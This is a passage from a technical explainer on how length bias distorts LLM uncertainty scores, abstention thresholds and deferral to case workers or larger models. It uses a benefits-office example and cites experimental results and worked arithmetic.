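$$\text{errors left} = \text{errors before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{spoiled}) - \text{wrong answers withheld}.$$

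Suppose the benefits assistant originally gets 60 of 200 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 50 questions, 35 of which it used to get wrong. Among the 150 it still answers, training corrects 10 wrong answers and makes 4 correct ones wrong. That leaves 60 − 35 − 10 + 4 = 19 errors, a selective risk of 12.7%. A threshold on the original model changes no answers, so it would leave 25 errors if it also withheld 50 answers, 35 of them wrong.

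The study compared TruthRL with outside thresholds applied to the original models, at equal coverage. On average, the original model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the per-token average and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good outside score at choosing which questions to decline, and its advantage came from answering better.

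This suggests an alternative, which the study calls TAPS. The developer trains the model only to answer correctly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and then applies an external threshold. The table compares average selective risk across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets. Both thresholds use a probe on the model's activations and are set to match the coverage of the trained method in the same row. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its rewards during training.

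| Method trained to abstain | Its own selective risk | Original model with a threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scores 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The original models with a threshold beat R-Tuning and UCPO without further training of the model itself. The results against TruthRL were closer. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Most of that advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TAPS did slightly worse on the other two models.

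Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama, and the office would have to handle this side effect. A probe fitted again after the training still worked fairly well.

### Questions that have no answer

Most of these experiments use questions that have a right answer, but AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models abstain on unanswerable ones. One of its main results, stated in its subtitle, is that "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". A model that has learned to work towards a final answer may produce one even when the question can't be answered. If the claimant asks how much rent help she will get but leaves out her income, the model could invent a figure during a long chain of reasoning.

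A confidence threshold may also miss questions with false assumptions, because the models in Wagner's tests were about as confident on them as on other questions. Rewarding only correct answers could make the problem worse, because the TAPS training set contains no questions the model should decline. The office needs test questions with missing facts and invented benefits, whichever approach it uses.

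### Which decisions to leave to the model

A threshold set outside the model is much easier to adjust than abstention trained into it. If two case workers are off sick, the office can lower the threshold that morning so that the model answers more questions. A model trained to abstain would need retraining to do the same. Adding a threshold to that model could only make it answer fewer questions, because it never writes the answers it declines to give.

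Moon's comparison shows how much this control can help. At $t = 0.5$, the twelve versions with the extra line answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy, while a threshold on calibrated P(True) answered 46%, with 71% accuracy. At $t = 0.75$, the threshold answered 17%, and the two methods' scores were too close to tell which was better. These thresholds were calibrated on marked answers from the same question sets. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, the threshold answered 29% of the questions at $t = 0.75$ and scored worse than both the extra line and always abstaining. An office with no marked questions of its own may therefore be better off with a cautious prompt until it has some.

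The outside rule also leaves a better record. The office has the draft, the score and the threshold for every withheld answer, so a case worker can later check whether the draft was right. When the model abstains by itself, there is no draft, so the office has to make it guess afterwards, as Zong and colleagues did, to find out whether it would have answered correctly.

It is sometimes hard to tell that a model has abstained. With Moon's rule alone, the model explicitly abstained in the first sentence of 12.7% of its replies, and the grading model classified another 7.7% as abstentions based on the rest of the reply. A program that looks for "I don't know" at the start would miss that second group, and those claimants would never reach a case worker. The office can have the model fill in a separate field that says whether it answered, but changing the reply format can itself change how often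 the model abstains, as Moon's extra line did.

An advantage of leaving the decision to the model is that it can ask which rent scheme the claimant is on, point out that a benefit doesn't exist, or answer only the part of the question it has guidance for. Scoring a finished draft doesn't provide these options. The office could allow the model these replies and still decide outside the model how to handle doubtful answers.

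A team using a model trained to abstain would have to repeat its tests whenever someone edits the prompt. The OLMo 3 model that Moon trained answered 1% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%.

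## Why uncertainty scores change with the length of an answer

A model answered far more often when Moon asked it for a reply of a few words. Short and long replies can also get different uncertainty scores, even when they give the same advice. The benefits assistant could tell the claimant "You may keep it", or it could write a paragraph that gives the same answer and explains how to report her new wages. Many uncertainty scores would differ between the two replies because one has more tokens.

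### Multiplying token probabilities

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.98, an answer of $T$ tokens has a sequence probability of $0.98^T$, which falls quickly as the answer gets longer.

| Tokens in the answer | Sequence probability | Negative log of the sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 4.04 |

If the office gives only answers with a sequence probability of at least 0.80, it withholds every answer longer than 11 tokens, although the model assigned the same probability to each token. The 40-token answer would need a probability of about 0.9975 for every token to match the five-token answer.

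The figure of 0.45 is correct as the probability of one exact wording. There are more ways to word a long answer than a short one, so each wording gets a smaller share of the probability. If a letter has ten places where either of two phrases would work, and the model splits its probability evenly at each, any one version of the letter has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The model may still be certain of what the letter should tell her, so it is a mistake to treat the probability of the wording as confidence in the advice.

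### Why averaging over-corrects

If every token has a probability of 0.98, the per-token average removes the effect of length exactly. But models are usually less sure of some parts of an answer than others. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Model Cascades* that FLAN-T5 Base, a small and now old model, gave later tokens higher probabilities on average than early ones when translating between French and English. Only long translations reach the later positions, so the averages there come from a different mix of texts. Grünefeld and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty fell as Qwen 2.5 worked through school mathematics problems, whether its answers were right or wrong.

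The same could easily happen with the question about rent. The first few tokens commit the assistant to "keep" or "lose", and much of what follows is standard wording. Suppose the first three tokens each have a probability of 0.7 and the rest each have 0.99. The average in the table is the geometric mean, which ranks answers in the same order as the per-token average.

| Tokens in the answer | Calculation | Sequence probability | Average token probability |
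|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.7^3 \times 0.99^2$ | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 40 | $0.7^3 \times 0.99^{37}$ | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Sequence probability ranks the short answer as more trustworthy, but the per-token average reverses the order, even though the long answer could be the short one followed by 35 tokens about how to report a change of circumstances.

To see why the two scores move in opposite directions, let $k$ tokens be doubtful, each with a negative log-probability of $a$, and let the other tokens have a smaller value, $b$. Then

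$$U_{\text{seq}} = ka + (T-k)b, \qquad U_{\text{avg}} = b + \frac{k(a-b)}{T}.$$

Each extra easy token adds $b$ to $U_{\text{seq}}$ but lowers $U_{\text{avg}}$, because it averages a fixed amount of uncertainty over more tokens. In the example, $U_{\text{avg}}$ is about $0.010 + 1.04/T$. If the office required an average token probability of 0.90, the five-token answer would fail, but adding six tokens of standard text would make it pass.

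The position of the doubtful tokens does not affect this calculation. The average falls with length whenever the number of doubtful tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Mean token entropy has the same weakness, since it also divides a total by the number of tokens.

*U-Space* (2026) tested how padding affects uncertainty scores in reasoning models. The experiment kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning between them without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Scores still changed, and some moved in opposite directions. *U-Space* attributes this to differences in how the scores combine the values of individual tokens.

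### How strongly scores follow length

Vashurin and colleagues measured these effects on eight sets of translations into English, a set of one-sentence news summaries and a set of school mathematics problems. They took 2,000 random examples from each set and fitted a straight line to each score against answer length, on normalized scales. A positive slope means that longer answers look more uncertain. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on four of the ten sets. The last row gives the slope for answer quality, where a positive number means longer answers were better.

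| | German to English | Russian to English | News summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.445 | 0.329 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Per-token average (perplexity) | −0.076 | −0.069 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.118 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Sampling entropy | 0.428 | 0.387 | 0.042 | 0.273 |
| Sampling entropy, length-normalized | −0.006 | −0.088 | −0.026 | 0.096 |
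| Lack of word overlap between samples | 0.059 | −0.153 | 0.029 | 0.219 |
| Quality of the answer | −0.027 | −0.100 | 0.062 | −0.277 |

The slopes have the signs that the arithmetic predicts. The slope for sequence probability was positive for all three models on all eight translation sets, ranging from 0.203 to 0.631. The slope for the per-token average was always negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.175. Averaging therefore left a smaller bias in the opposite direction on translation. On the summaries, the average followed length more closely than sequence probability did.

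Translation is a good test because the length of a translation depends mostly on the length of the original sentence, so a long translation need not be a bad one. Vashurin and colleagues conclude that translation quality is largely independent of length. However, when they fitted a line of quality against length for each combination of three models, eight translation sets and three quality measures, 45 of the 72 slopes differed significantly from zero. None was larger than 0.176 in either direction, so differences in quality can explain only a small part of the slopes for sequence probability.

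### Scores based on several samples

Drawing several answers doesn't remove the bias if the score then uses their sequence probabilities. The sampling entropy in the table is the average negative log-probability of $M$ sampled answers:

$$U_{\text{MC}}(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y^{(i)} \mid x).$$

For the five sampled answers about rent help, with sequence probabilities of 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.39 and 0.05, this gives a score of 2.04. If the assistant ended every sample with the same 20-token sentence, at 0.98 per token, the score would rise to 2.44 even though the samples would disagree no more than before. The normalized version divides each sample's log-probability by its length before averaging, so it can over-correct, as the per-token average can. Its slope was near zero for Llama on the German translations, but −0.171 for EuroLLM 9B on the Russian ones.

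Semantic entropy compares groups of answers. If all five samples end with the extra sentence, each sequence probability shrinks by the same factor and the groups' shares don't change. If only "You may keep it" comes with the extra sentence, its probability falls from 0.39 to 0.26 and its share from 0.46 to 0.37, while the share of the answers saying that the help would end rises from 0.48 to 0.56. That group now has a clear lead because the other answer used more words. The semantic entropy stays at about 0.88, so it doesn't reflect the change. The discrete version only counts samples, so the extra sentence doesn't affect it.

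Lau and colleagues' uncertainty score for models that take images, audio and video has two parts. The first measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning, and the second averages $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the sequence probability of sample $i$. If each token has probability 0.98, $1 - p_i$ is 0.10 for a five-token answer and 0.9997 for a 400-token answer. Raising the probability to 0.99 per token only lowers the 400-token value to 0.98, so for long answers the second part barely differs between a fairly sure model and a less sure one. Lau and colleagues consider length-normalized variants for long answers.

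Scores that compare only the text of the samples aren't affected by length in this way, but they can still depend on it. The slope for word overlap was small on the German translations and the summaries, but larger on the Russian translations and mathematics. Vashurin and colleagues point out a different problem with scores that compare meaning. The models used to judge similarity have often been trained on shorter texts, so they judge long ones less reliably.

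### When long answers really are worse

On school mathematics, accuracy fell as answers got longer, with a slope of −0.277 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.190 for Gemma 2 9B. Harder problems take more steps to solve, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. A good uncertainty score should therefore be higher for longer answers on this task. Length bias is only the part of a score's change with length that isn't matched by a change in the error rate.

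Suppose the office estimates the chance of error as one minus the sequence probability, and every token again has a probability of 0.98. It marks a few hundred answers of each length and compares the results.

| | 5-token answers | 40-token answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| One minus the sequence probability | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| One minus the average token probability | 2% | 2% | 0 points |

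The estimate based on sequence probability rises by 45 points, of which 15 reflect a real difference between answers of the two lengths and 30 are bias. The average gives both lengths the same score, so it misses the real difference. Calibrating the average can't restore this difference unless the calibration map also takes answer length into account.

The slopes measured by Vashurin and colleagues allow roughly the same comparison if their normalized scales are similar enough. On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy fell with length at a slope of −0.277, so uncertainty should have risen at about +0.277. Sequence probability was too steep, at 0.418, and both per-token scores sloped the wrong way, making long answers look safer when they were riskier. Sampling entropy came very close, at 0.273. On the German translations, however, sampling entropy's slope of 0.428 was almost entirely bias.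 On the summaries, quality rose slightly with length, so uncertainty should have fallen slightly. The per-token average fell about four times too steeply, while sequence probability rose.

Vashurin and colleagues therefore propose a correction that treats the two kinds of dependence separately. The office would need marked answers to know which kind it has.

Long answers can also be worse because the model has started to repeat itself. Gupta and colleagues found that FLAN-T5's longest translations often repeated the same phrase many times. Their experiment passed doubtful translations from a small model to a larger one. A rule based on sequence probability had a strong tendency to pass on longer translations. An ideal rule, based on how much the larger model would improve each translation, had the same tendency but only moderately, so here too part of the tendency was justified.

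The way people mark answers can also create a link between length and correctness. If a letter contains six independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, the whole letter has only about a 0.74 chance of being right. An assistant that writes longer letters will have more of them marked wrong, even if its individual claims are as reliable as before. An office that sends whole letters faces this risk, though it could reduce it by sending only the claims the recipient needs. The marking may also favour answers of a certain length, which is a problem when testing uncertainty scores.

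Longer reasoning can also go with fewer errors. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the quarter of cases with its shortest reasoning and 0.58 in the quarter with its longest, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented causal links. Results varied widely within each quarter, and the correlation with length was significant for only two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, and weak for both. If an office withheld answers on this task because the reasoning was long, it would, if anything, withhold the better ones.

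### The length of a reasoning chain as a score

Some researchers use length itself as the uncertainty score. They count the tokens in the model's reasoning and treat a longer chain as a sign of doubt. This takes no extra computation and doesn't require token probabilities. On all four benchmarks in *U-Space*, the median length of chains that ended in a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of chains that ended in a right one. The two groups still overlapped a great deal, so length is more informative about a large batch of answers than about any single answer.

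According to Althoubi, Devic and colleagues tested this score in a 2026 paper, using six models and ten benchmarks of knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Chain length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. The researchers concluded that reasoning training "fundamentally alters the relationship between trace length and correctness."

Althoubi disagrees with that general conclusion. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across the models he tested, with an average of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC. He had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link with length, but reports that it did not.

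He attributes this to the format of the questions. Answers to multiple-choice questions vary little in length, while solutions to open-ended mathematics problems may take a few lines or many pages, depending on the difficulty. His own results differ by format as this explanation predicts.

| Study and questions | Lowest AUROC of length | Highest AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Althoubi, open-ended mathematics | 0.757 | 0.965 |
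| Althoubi, multiple choice | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| Devic and colleagues, reasoning models | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Devic and colleagues, base models | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The Gemma result is good evidence that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training, but it doesn't show that such training has no effect. On the questions that Devic and colleagues used, reasoning models still did better than base models, and format alone doesn't explain that difference. Comparing the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off doesn't isolate the effect of training, because switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training. With reasoning on, the AUROC of length was slightly higher for both sizes, at 0.868 compared with 0.838 for the smaller model and 0.865 compared with 0.854 for the larger. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions were about mathematics, so his results don't separate the effect of format from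 that of subject.

The AUROC of 0.965 comes from only 83 competition problems, and part of it may reflect responses that were cut off, because Althoubi capped every response at 32,768 tokens. A response that reaches this limit has the maximum length and usually has no final answer to mark as correct. On the same 83 problems, 9.6% of the responses from Olmo-3-Think-7B were not correct, and more than a third of these contained no answer. The office could catch such cases without an uncertainty score by checking whether the model had finished.

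### Why a length score transfers badly

Of the main signals that Althoubi compared, length carried over least well from mathematics to other benchmarks. For all eight models, its AUROC was lower on the four other benchmarks combined than on the 500 mathematics problems, by between 0.079 and 0.220. The AUROC of agreement between samples fell for seven models, by at most 0.167, while that of log-probability rose for six.

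One likely reason is that a normal length for one task is unusual for another. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,251 tokens on the 500 mathematics problems, 16,058 on a harder mathematics competition and 4,896 on a broad multiple-choice test. A chain of 10,000 tokens would be long for the 500 problems and the multiple-choice test but short for the competition. Similarly, if an office set a length threshold using questions about opening hours, it could flag sound answers about appeals as uncertain, because they take more working. Separately, Devic and colleagues found that length worked less well on the hardest questions within a benchmark.

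A score can also depend on length when it seems to measure something else, such as how much doubt the model expresses. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses to the 500 problems. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but longer responses tend to contain more of these expressions. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Since the count predicted errors only because length did, the office should expect it to transfer as badly as length does.

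### Evidence against a general length effect

Agnimo and colleagues found no recurring relationship between length and the uncertainty scores they studied. They looked for one only in RAGTruth, which contains summaries, answers based on a passage and descriptions of data, because responses in their other tasks varied less in length or, in one case, were very short. Human annotators had marked the statements in each RAGTruth response that the source material did not support. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with at least one such statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

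The number of tokens in a response had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores. To compare only responses of similar length, Agnimo and colleagues then tested the scores separately within each fifth of the responses.

| Score | Model | AUROC within the fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Average over the fifths | 0.54–0.57 |
| Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability | Mistral-7B | 0.64–0.75 |
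| Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability | Both Llama 2 models | Near or below 0.5 |
| A score that adds up attention weights | Llama-2-13B | 0.50–0.77, rising with length |

The two probability scores clearly measured something besides length for Mistral-7B, but they were of little use for the Llama models when the responses were about equally long. The attention score improved with length on Llama-2-13B but not on Mistral-7B. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain how well all the scores perform, and that their overall averages may hide some effects of length.

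This is consistent with the slopes that Vashurin and colleagues found. A score can rank answers of similar length well and still be too high for every long answer. Agnimo and colleagues measured the ranking within each fifth, while a slope measures how the score shifts between fifths. That shift affects a single threshold for all lengths, even when the score ranks answers of similar length well. RAGTruth also mixes three kinds of task, so some of the link between length and errors may come from the kind of text the model was writing.

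Normalizing for length makes little difference in some other comparisons. Sequence probability and the per-token average performed about equally well on Goloburda and colleagues' questions with one right answer, and on the household agent's actions. Those actions were one-line commands, so dividing by length couldn't change their ranking much. Length is more likely to affect the benefits assistant's scores, because its answers may range from five words to three paragraphs.

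## What length bias does to abstention and deferral

Suppose an office gets 1,000 questions in a week and its case workers can handle 500 of them. The assistant drafts an answer to every question. Half the drafts are short and half are long, and 80% of each kind are right. The office sends out the 500 drafts with the lowest uncertainty scores and passes the other 500 questions to the case workers.

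Correctness doesn't depend on length here, so a fair score picks the best 250 drafts of each length, and 10 of each 250 are wrong. A biased score might rank drafts of the same length in the same order as the fair score does, but add a penalty for length. Suppose it picks 450 short drafts, 70 of them wrong, and 50 long ones, one of them wrong.

| | Fair score | Score biased against length |
|---|---|---|
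| Short answers sent | 250 (10 wrong) | 450 (70 wrong) |
| Long answers sent | 250 (10 wrong) | 50 (1 wrong) |
| Selective risk | 4% | 14.2% |
| Questions passed on although the short draft was right | 160 | 20 |
| Questions passed on although the long draft was right | 160 | 351 |
| Questions passed on because the draft was wrong | 180 | 129 |

Coverage is 50% with either score. Among the answered questions, the bias replaces 200 long drafts, 9 of them wrong, with 200 short ones, 60 of them wrong. That adds 51 errors a week, or 1,020 hours at 20 hours per error. The case workers spend much of their time on 351 questions that the assistant had already answered correctly in long drafts. If the system abstained instead of deferring, those 351 claimants would get no answer.

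The office might not notice the problem, because the biased score still looks useful compared with sending 500 drafts at random, which would give a selective risk of 20%.

### When the bias favours long answers

The per-token average tends to make long answers look safer. If this bias were equally strong, the office would send 450 long drafts with 70 errors and 50 short ones with one error, so the selective risk would again be 14.2%.

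This bias is a bigger concern when long answers are wrong more often. In the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, long answers were wrong more often in school mathematics, but the per-token average still fell with length. Suppose 90% of the short drafts and 70% of the long ones are right, so the assistant is still right on 800 questions.

| | Fair score | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers sent | 320 (9 wrong) | 150 (2 wrong) |
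| Long answers sent | 180 (11 wrong) | 350 (55 wrong) |
| Selective risk | 4% | 11.4% |

The fair score now lets through more short answers than long ones, because the short ones are more reliable. The per-token average lets through more long answers than short ones, and 55 of those long answers are wrong, compared with 11 under the fair score.

### One threshold becomes several

Several consequences of length bias can be derived by arithmetic, without an experiment. Let $s$ be a fair estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, and suppose that the biased score adds a fixed amount $b$ for each of the answer's $T$ tokens. The rule "answer if the score is at most $\tau$" then becomes

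$$s + bT \le \tau, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \tau - bT.$$

The office set one threshold, but the system applies a different one at each length, and the differences are large when $\tau = 0.20$ and $b = 0.004$.

| Tokens in the answer | Highest chance of error that the rule accepts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 40 | 4% |
| 60 | No answer passes |

Chow's rule sets the same minimum chance of being right for drafts of every length, as long as the costs are the same. With the case workers' costs used earlier, that minimum was 0.85. In the example with 1,000 questions, the office sent 200 extra short drafts, which were right 70% of the time, in place of 200 long drafts that were right 95.5% of the time. Under the rule, it should have withheld those short drafts and sent the long ones.

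*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) reports that the negative log of the sequence probability for Llama 3.1 8B, where a higher score means less certainty, averaged 1.3 for answers to trivia questions and 21.2 for news summaries. A threshold of 5 would pass a typical trivia answer and stop a typical summary, even though the model was slightly more certain of the summaries by the per-token average (0.219, compared with 0.238 for the trivia answers).

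### What happens to calibration and guarantees

A strictly increasing calibration map leaves the ranking unchanged, so the office would send the same 450 short drafts and 50 long ones. The calibrated numbers can also be misleading. Suppose 100 short drafts and 100 long ones have the same raw score, and 70 of the short ones and 96 of the long ones are right. Calibration gives all 200 a confidence of 0.83, which is correct on average but too high for the short drafts and too low for the long ones. An office with a threshold of 0.85 would withhold all 200, including the 96 long drafts that were right. Isotonic regression has the same problem, because it also uses only the score.

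An overall guarantee can also hold while one length group exceeds the error limit, as could happen with the parents asking about childcare. If the office had set a 15% limit with Dong and Shinnou's method, the biased score would have met it with an overall error rate of 14.2%, even though 15.6% of the short answers were wrong. The breach is small because short answers make up 90% of those sent, which keeps the overall rate close to theirs.

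It can be much larger if the score favours a rare kind of answer. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 drafts are long, and a per-token average lets nearly all of them through.

| | Answers sent | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 410 | 8 | 2% |
| Long | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| All | 500 | 35 | 7% |

If these were the results on a calibration set, with one threshold fixed in advance, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the overall error rate would be about 9%. The office could certify an overall error rate below 10% while nearly a third of its long answers were wrong. In general, if a group makes up a share $w$ of the answers sent, an overall limit of $\alpha$ allows that group an error rate of up to $\alpha/w$. Here $w$ is 0.18, so a 10% limit on all answers would allow up to 56% of the long ones to be wrong.

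### A longer prompt can change coverage

Suppose the office now tells the assistant to explain every answer fully, and all 1,000 drafts become long. Assume the advice is as accurate as before, and long drafts still pass the old threshold equally often and with the same error rate. The table again uses the first example, in which 80% of the drafts of each length were right.

| | Before: 500 short and 500 long | After: 1,000 long |
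|---|---|---|
| Score biased against length | 500 sent, 71 wrong (14.2%) | 100 sent, 2 wrong (2%) |
| Score biased towards length | 500 sent, 71 wrong (14.2%) | 900 sent, 140 wrong (15.6%) |

When the score penalises length, the case workers get 900 questions instead of 500. When it favours length, they get only 100, but the number of wrong answers nearly doubles and the error rate rises above the 15% limit.

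The prompt change would undermine the certificate even if the error rate had stayed below 15%, because the calibration answers came from the old prompt and are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. A prompt can also affect the scores in ways other than length. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that small changes to the examples in a prompt, or to how the system picks its tokens, can outweigh the effects that researchers want to measure. The office should repeat its calibration after such a change. If it only wants to add standard wording, such as how to report new wages, it can do so after scoring the draft, so that the wording doesn't affect the score.

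### Hours in the review queue

The examples so far have limited the number of questions case workers can take, but their working hours are also limited. Suppose a question that needs a long answer takes a case worker 15 minutes and one that needs a short answer takes 5. The queue always contains 500 questions, but the workload depends on how many of them need long answers, which varies with the score used.

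| Score | Short-answer questions in the queue | Long-answer questions in the queue | Case workers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 250 | 250 | 83 hours |
| Biased against length | 50 | 450 | 117 hours |
| Biased towards length | 450 | 50 | 50 hours |

If the score is biased against long answers, an office that had planned for 83 hours of work a week would fall 34 hours further behind each week. The opposite bias lightens the workload but isn't an improvement, because the assistant sends 71 wrong answers instead of 20.

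Something similar can happen when a small model defers to a larger one, though with long prompts instead of long answers. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) compared its own method with deferral based on the small model's highest probability. In most cases, the probability rule deferred longer prompts. These take more computation to process, so a count of deferrals can understate the computation to plan for.

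### The first tests in model cascades

Most of the direct evidence comes from cascades, in which a small model answers first and defers some questions to a larger one. Gupta and colleagues began the systematic study of deferral rules for language model cascades. Their main experiments paired FLAN-T5 Base with FLAN-T5 Large on classification, question answering, reading comprehension, reasoning and translation. The prompts included a few worked examples, and both models always generated the most probable next token.

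For each score, they varied the share of questions deferred from none to all and plotted the quality of the final answers. The area under this curve is the average quality over all deferral rates. They compared it with the area under the curve for random deferral. The table shows six of their 17 tasks, with the average length of the reference answers.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Sequence probability, compared with random | Per-token average, compared with random |
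|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.0 | −13.1% | +3.6% |
| Questions in Swahili | 12.2 | +9.7% | −5.2% |
| Questions in Indonesian | 10.3 | +7.4% | +3.9% |
| French to English | 35.3 | +2.8% | −1.0% |
| German to French | 33.6 | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Classifying film reviews | 1 | +1.2% | +1.2% |

Neither score was reliably better. Sequence probability had the larger area on nine tasks and the per-token average on four, and they tied on the other four. Two of the ties were on tasks with one-token answers, where dividing by length changes nothing.

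Gupta and colleagues examined how length affected deferral decisions in French-to-English translation. They found that deferring by sequence probability flagged long translations too often, while deferring by the per-token average flagged short ones too often. They found the same pattern with beam search, which compares several partial translations as the model writes. Deferring long translations was partly justified, which may be why the per-token average did worse than random deferral on this task.

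The percentages make some differences look larger than they are. On TriviaQA, average accuracy was 7.3% with sequence probability and about 8.4% with random deferral, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. The Swahili test had only 499 questions, so the 2.3-point gap between the two scores there was about 11 questions.

### Why the TriviaQA result is hard to interpret

The 13.1% loss on TriviaQA may have a cause other than length bias. A score can also do worse than random deferral if it picks out questions that the larger model gets wrong too.

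Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula that separates these effects. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ be the accuracies of the small and large models. Let $A_S$ be the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and $A_L$ the AUROC of that same confidence for predicting whether the large model is right. For answers marked right or wrong, the average gain in accuracy over random deferral is

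$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_L(1-\pi_L)\left(A_L-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the small model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the large one answers 80% correctly, and $A_S$ is 0.75. If the small model's confidence carries no information about the large model's answers, $A_L$ is 0.5 and the gain is 6 percentage points. If the same questions are hard for both models and $A_L$ is also 0.75, the gain falls to 2 points. The score finds the small model's errors equally well in both cases, but deferring corrects fewer of them in the second.

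The models that Gupta and colleagues used were very weak on TriviaQA. If their accuracies were 6% and 11%, which is roughly consistent with the published curves, and both AUROCs were 0.7, the formula would give a loss of about 0.8 points compared with random deferral, close to the 1.1 points measured. This calculation doesn't involve length. Confidence-based deferral does worse than random deferral here because the lowest-confidence questions are mostly ones that neither model can answer.

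Their AUROC measurements also fit this explanation. At picking out the TriviaQA questions on which the larger model did better, sequence probability scored 0.31, so it usually gave those questions lower priority for deferral than the others, while the per-token average scored 0.53. Dividing by length changed which questions the system deferred, but that doesn't establish how much of the 13.1% loss came from length bias. The length plots for the translations are better evidence of the bias itself.

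### Later cascades and human reviewers

FLAN-T5 is an old model family. Soiffer and colleagues ran the closest replication with newer models. They tested the same two scores on small models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, as well as two older ones, with Llama 3.1 70B as the larger model. They tested ten small models on each of three translation tasks and nine on one set of news summaries.

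| | Three translation tasks | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability beat random deferral | 30 of 30 | 5 of 9 |
| Per-token average beat random deferral | 30 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Per-token average beat sequence probability | 29 of 30 | 8 of 9 |

The results for summaries suggest that sequence probability can still do worse than random deferral with newer models. The largest loss was 2.7%, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, for which the per-token average gained 2.5%. These differences are small, and Soiffer and colleagues caution that their measure of summary quality, word overlap with one reference summary, is very noisy.

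The per-token average also did better on French-to-English translation, where Gupta and colleagues had found the opposite. Newer small models can't fully explain the difference, because the per-token average also did better when the older FLAN-T5 Large deferred to Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts and the larger model had changed too. An office therefore can't assume that a score that worked in one cascade will work in another, even on the same task.

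Bouchard's more recent experiments used eight models, including GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. Cascades of up to two models that used a length-normalized probability were 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Averaging can therefore be useful despite its bias. But Bouchard did not test the unnormalized sequence probability, so these results don't show which score is better.

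No known study repeats the comparison with human reviewers in place of the larger model. Research on uncertainty scores often stops before that stage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers rarely evaluate these scores as part of the whole policy for answering or abstaining.

Bouchard's formula gives some idea of the gain from deferring to case workers if their accuracy replaces $\pi_L$. If the assistant is right on 80% of the questions and the case workers on 95%, the weight on the first term is 0.16 and the weight on the second is 0.0475. The gain would then depend mainly on how well the score ranks the assistant's own answers, so a ranking distorted by length would probably do more harm than in a cascade where the larger model often fails too.

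## Removing length bias from the scores

If the office knows how a score usually changes with length, it can compare each answer's score with those of other answers of the same length. An uncertainty score of 2.6 may be close to normal for a 60-token answer, even if it looks doubtful next to a 10-token answer's score of 1.2.

### Subtracting the usual score for the length

Vashurin and colleagues make this comparison with a straight line, in a method they call UNCERTAINTY-LINE. The office takes a batch of past answers and uses linear regression to predict the uncertainty score from the number of tokens $T$:

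$$\hat u(T) = \alpha T + \beta.$$

For each new answer, the method subtracts the score predicted from the answer's length, $\hat u(T)$, from the actual score, $u$. If the fitted line is $\hat u(T) = 0.03T + 0.6$, the corrected score is $u - (0.03T + 0.6)$.

| Tokens in the answer | Score | Score predicted from length | Remainder |
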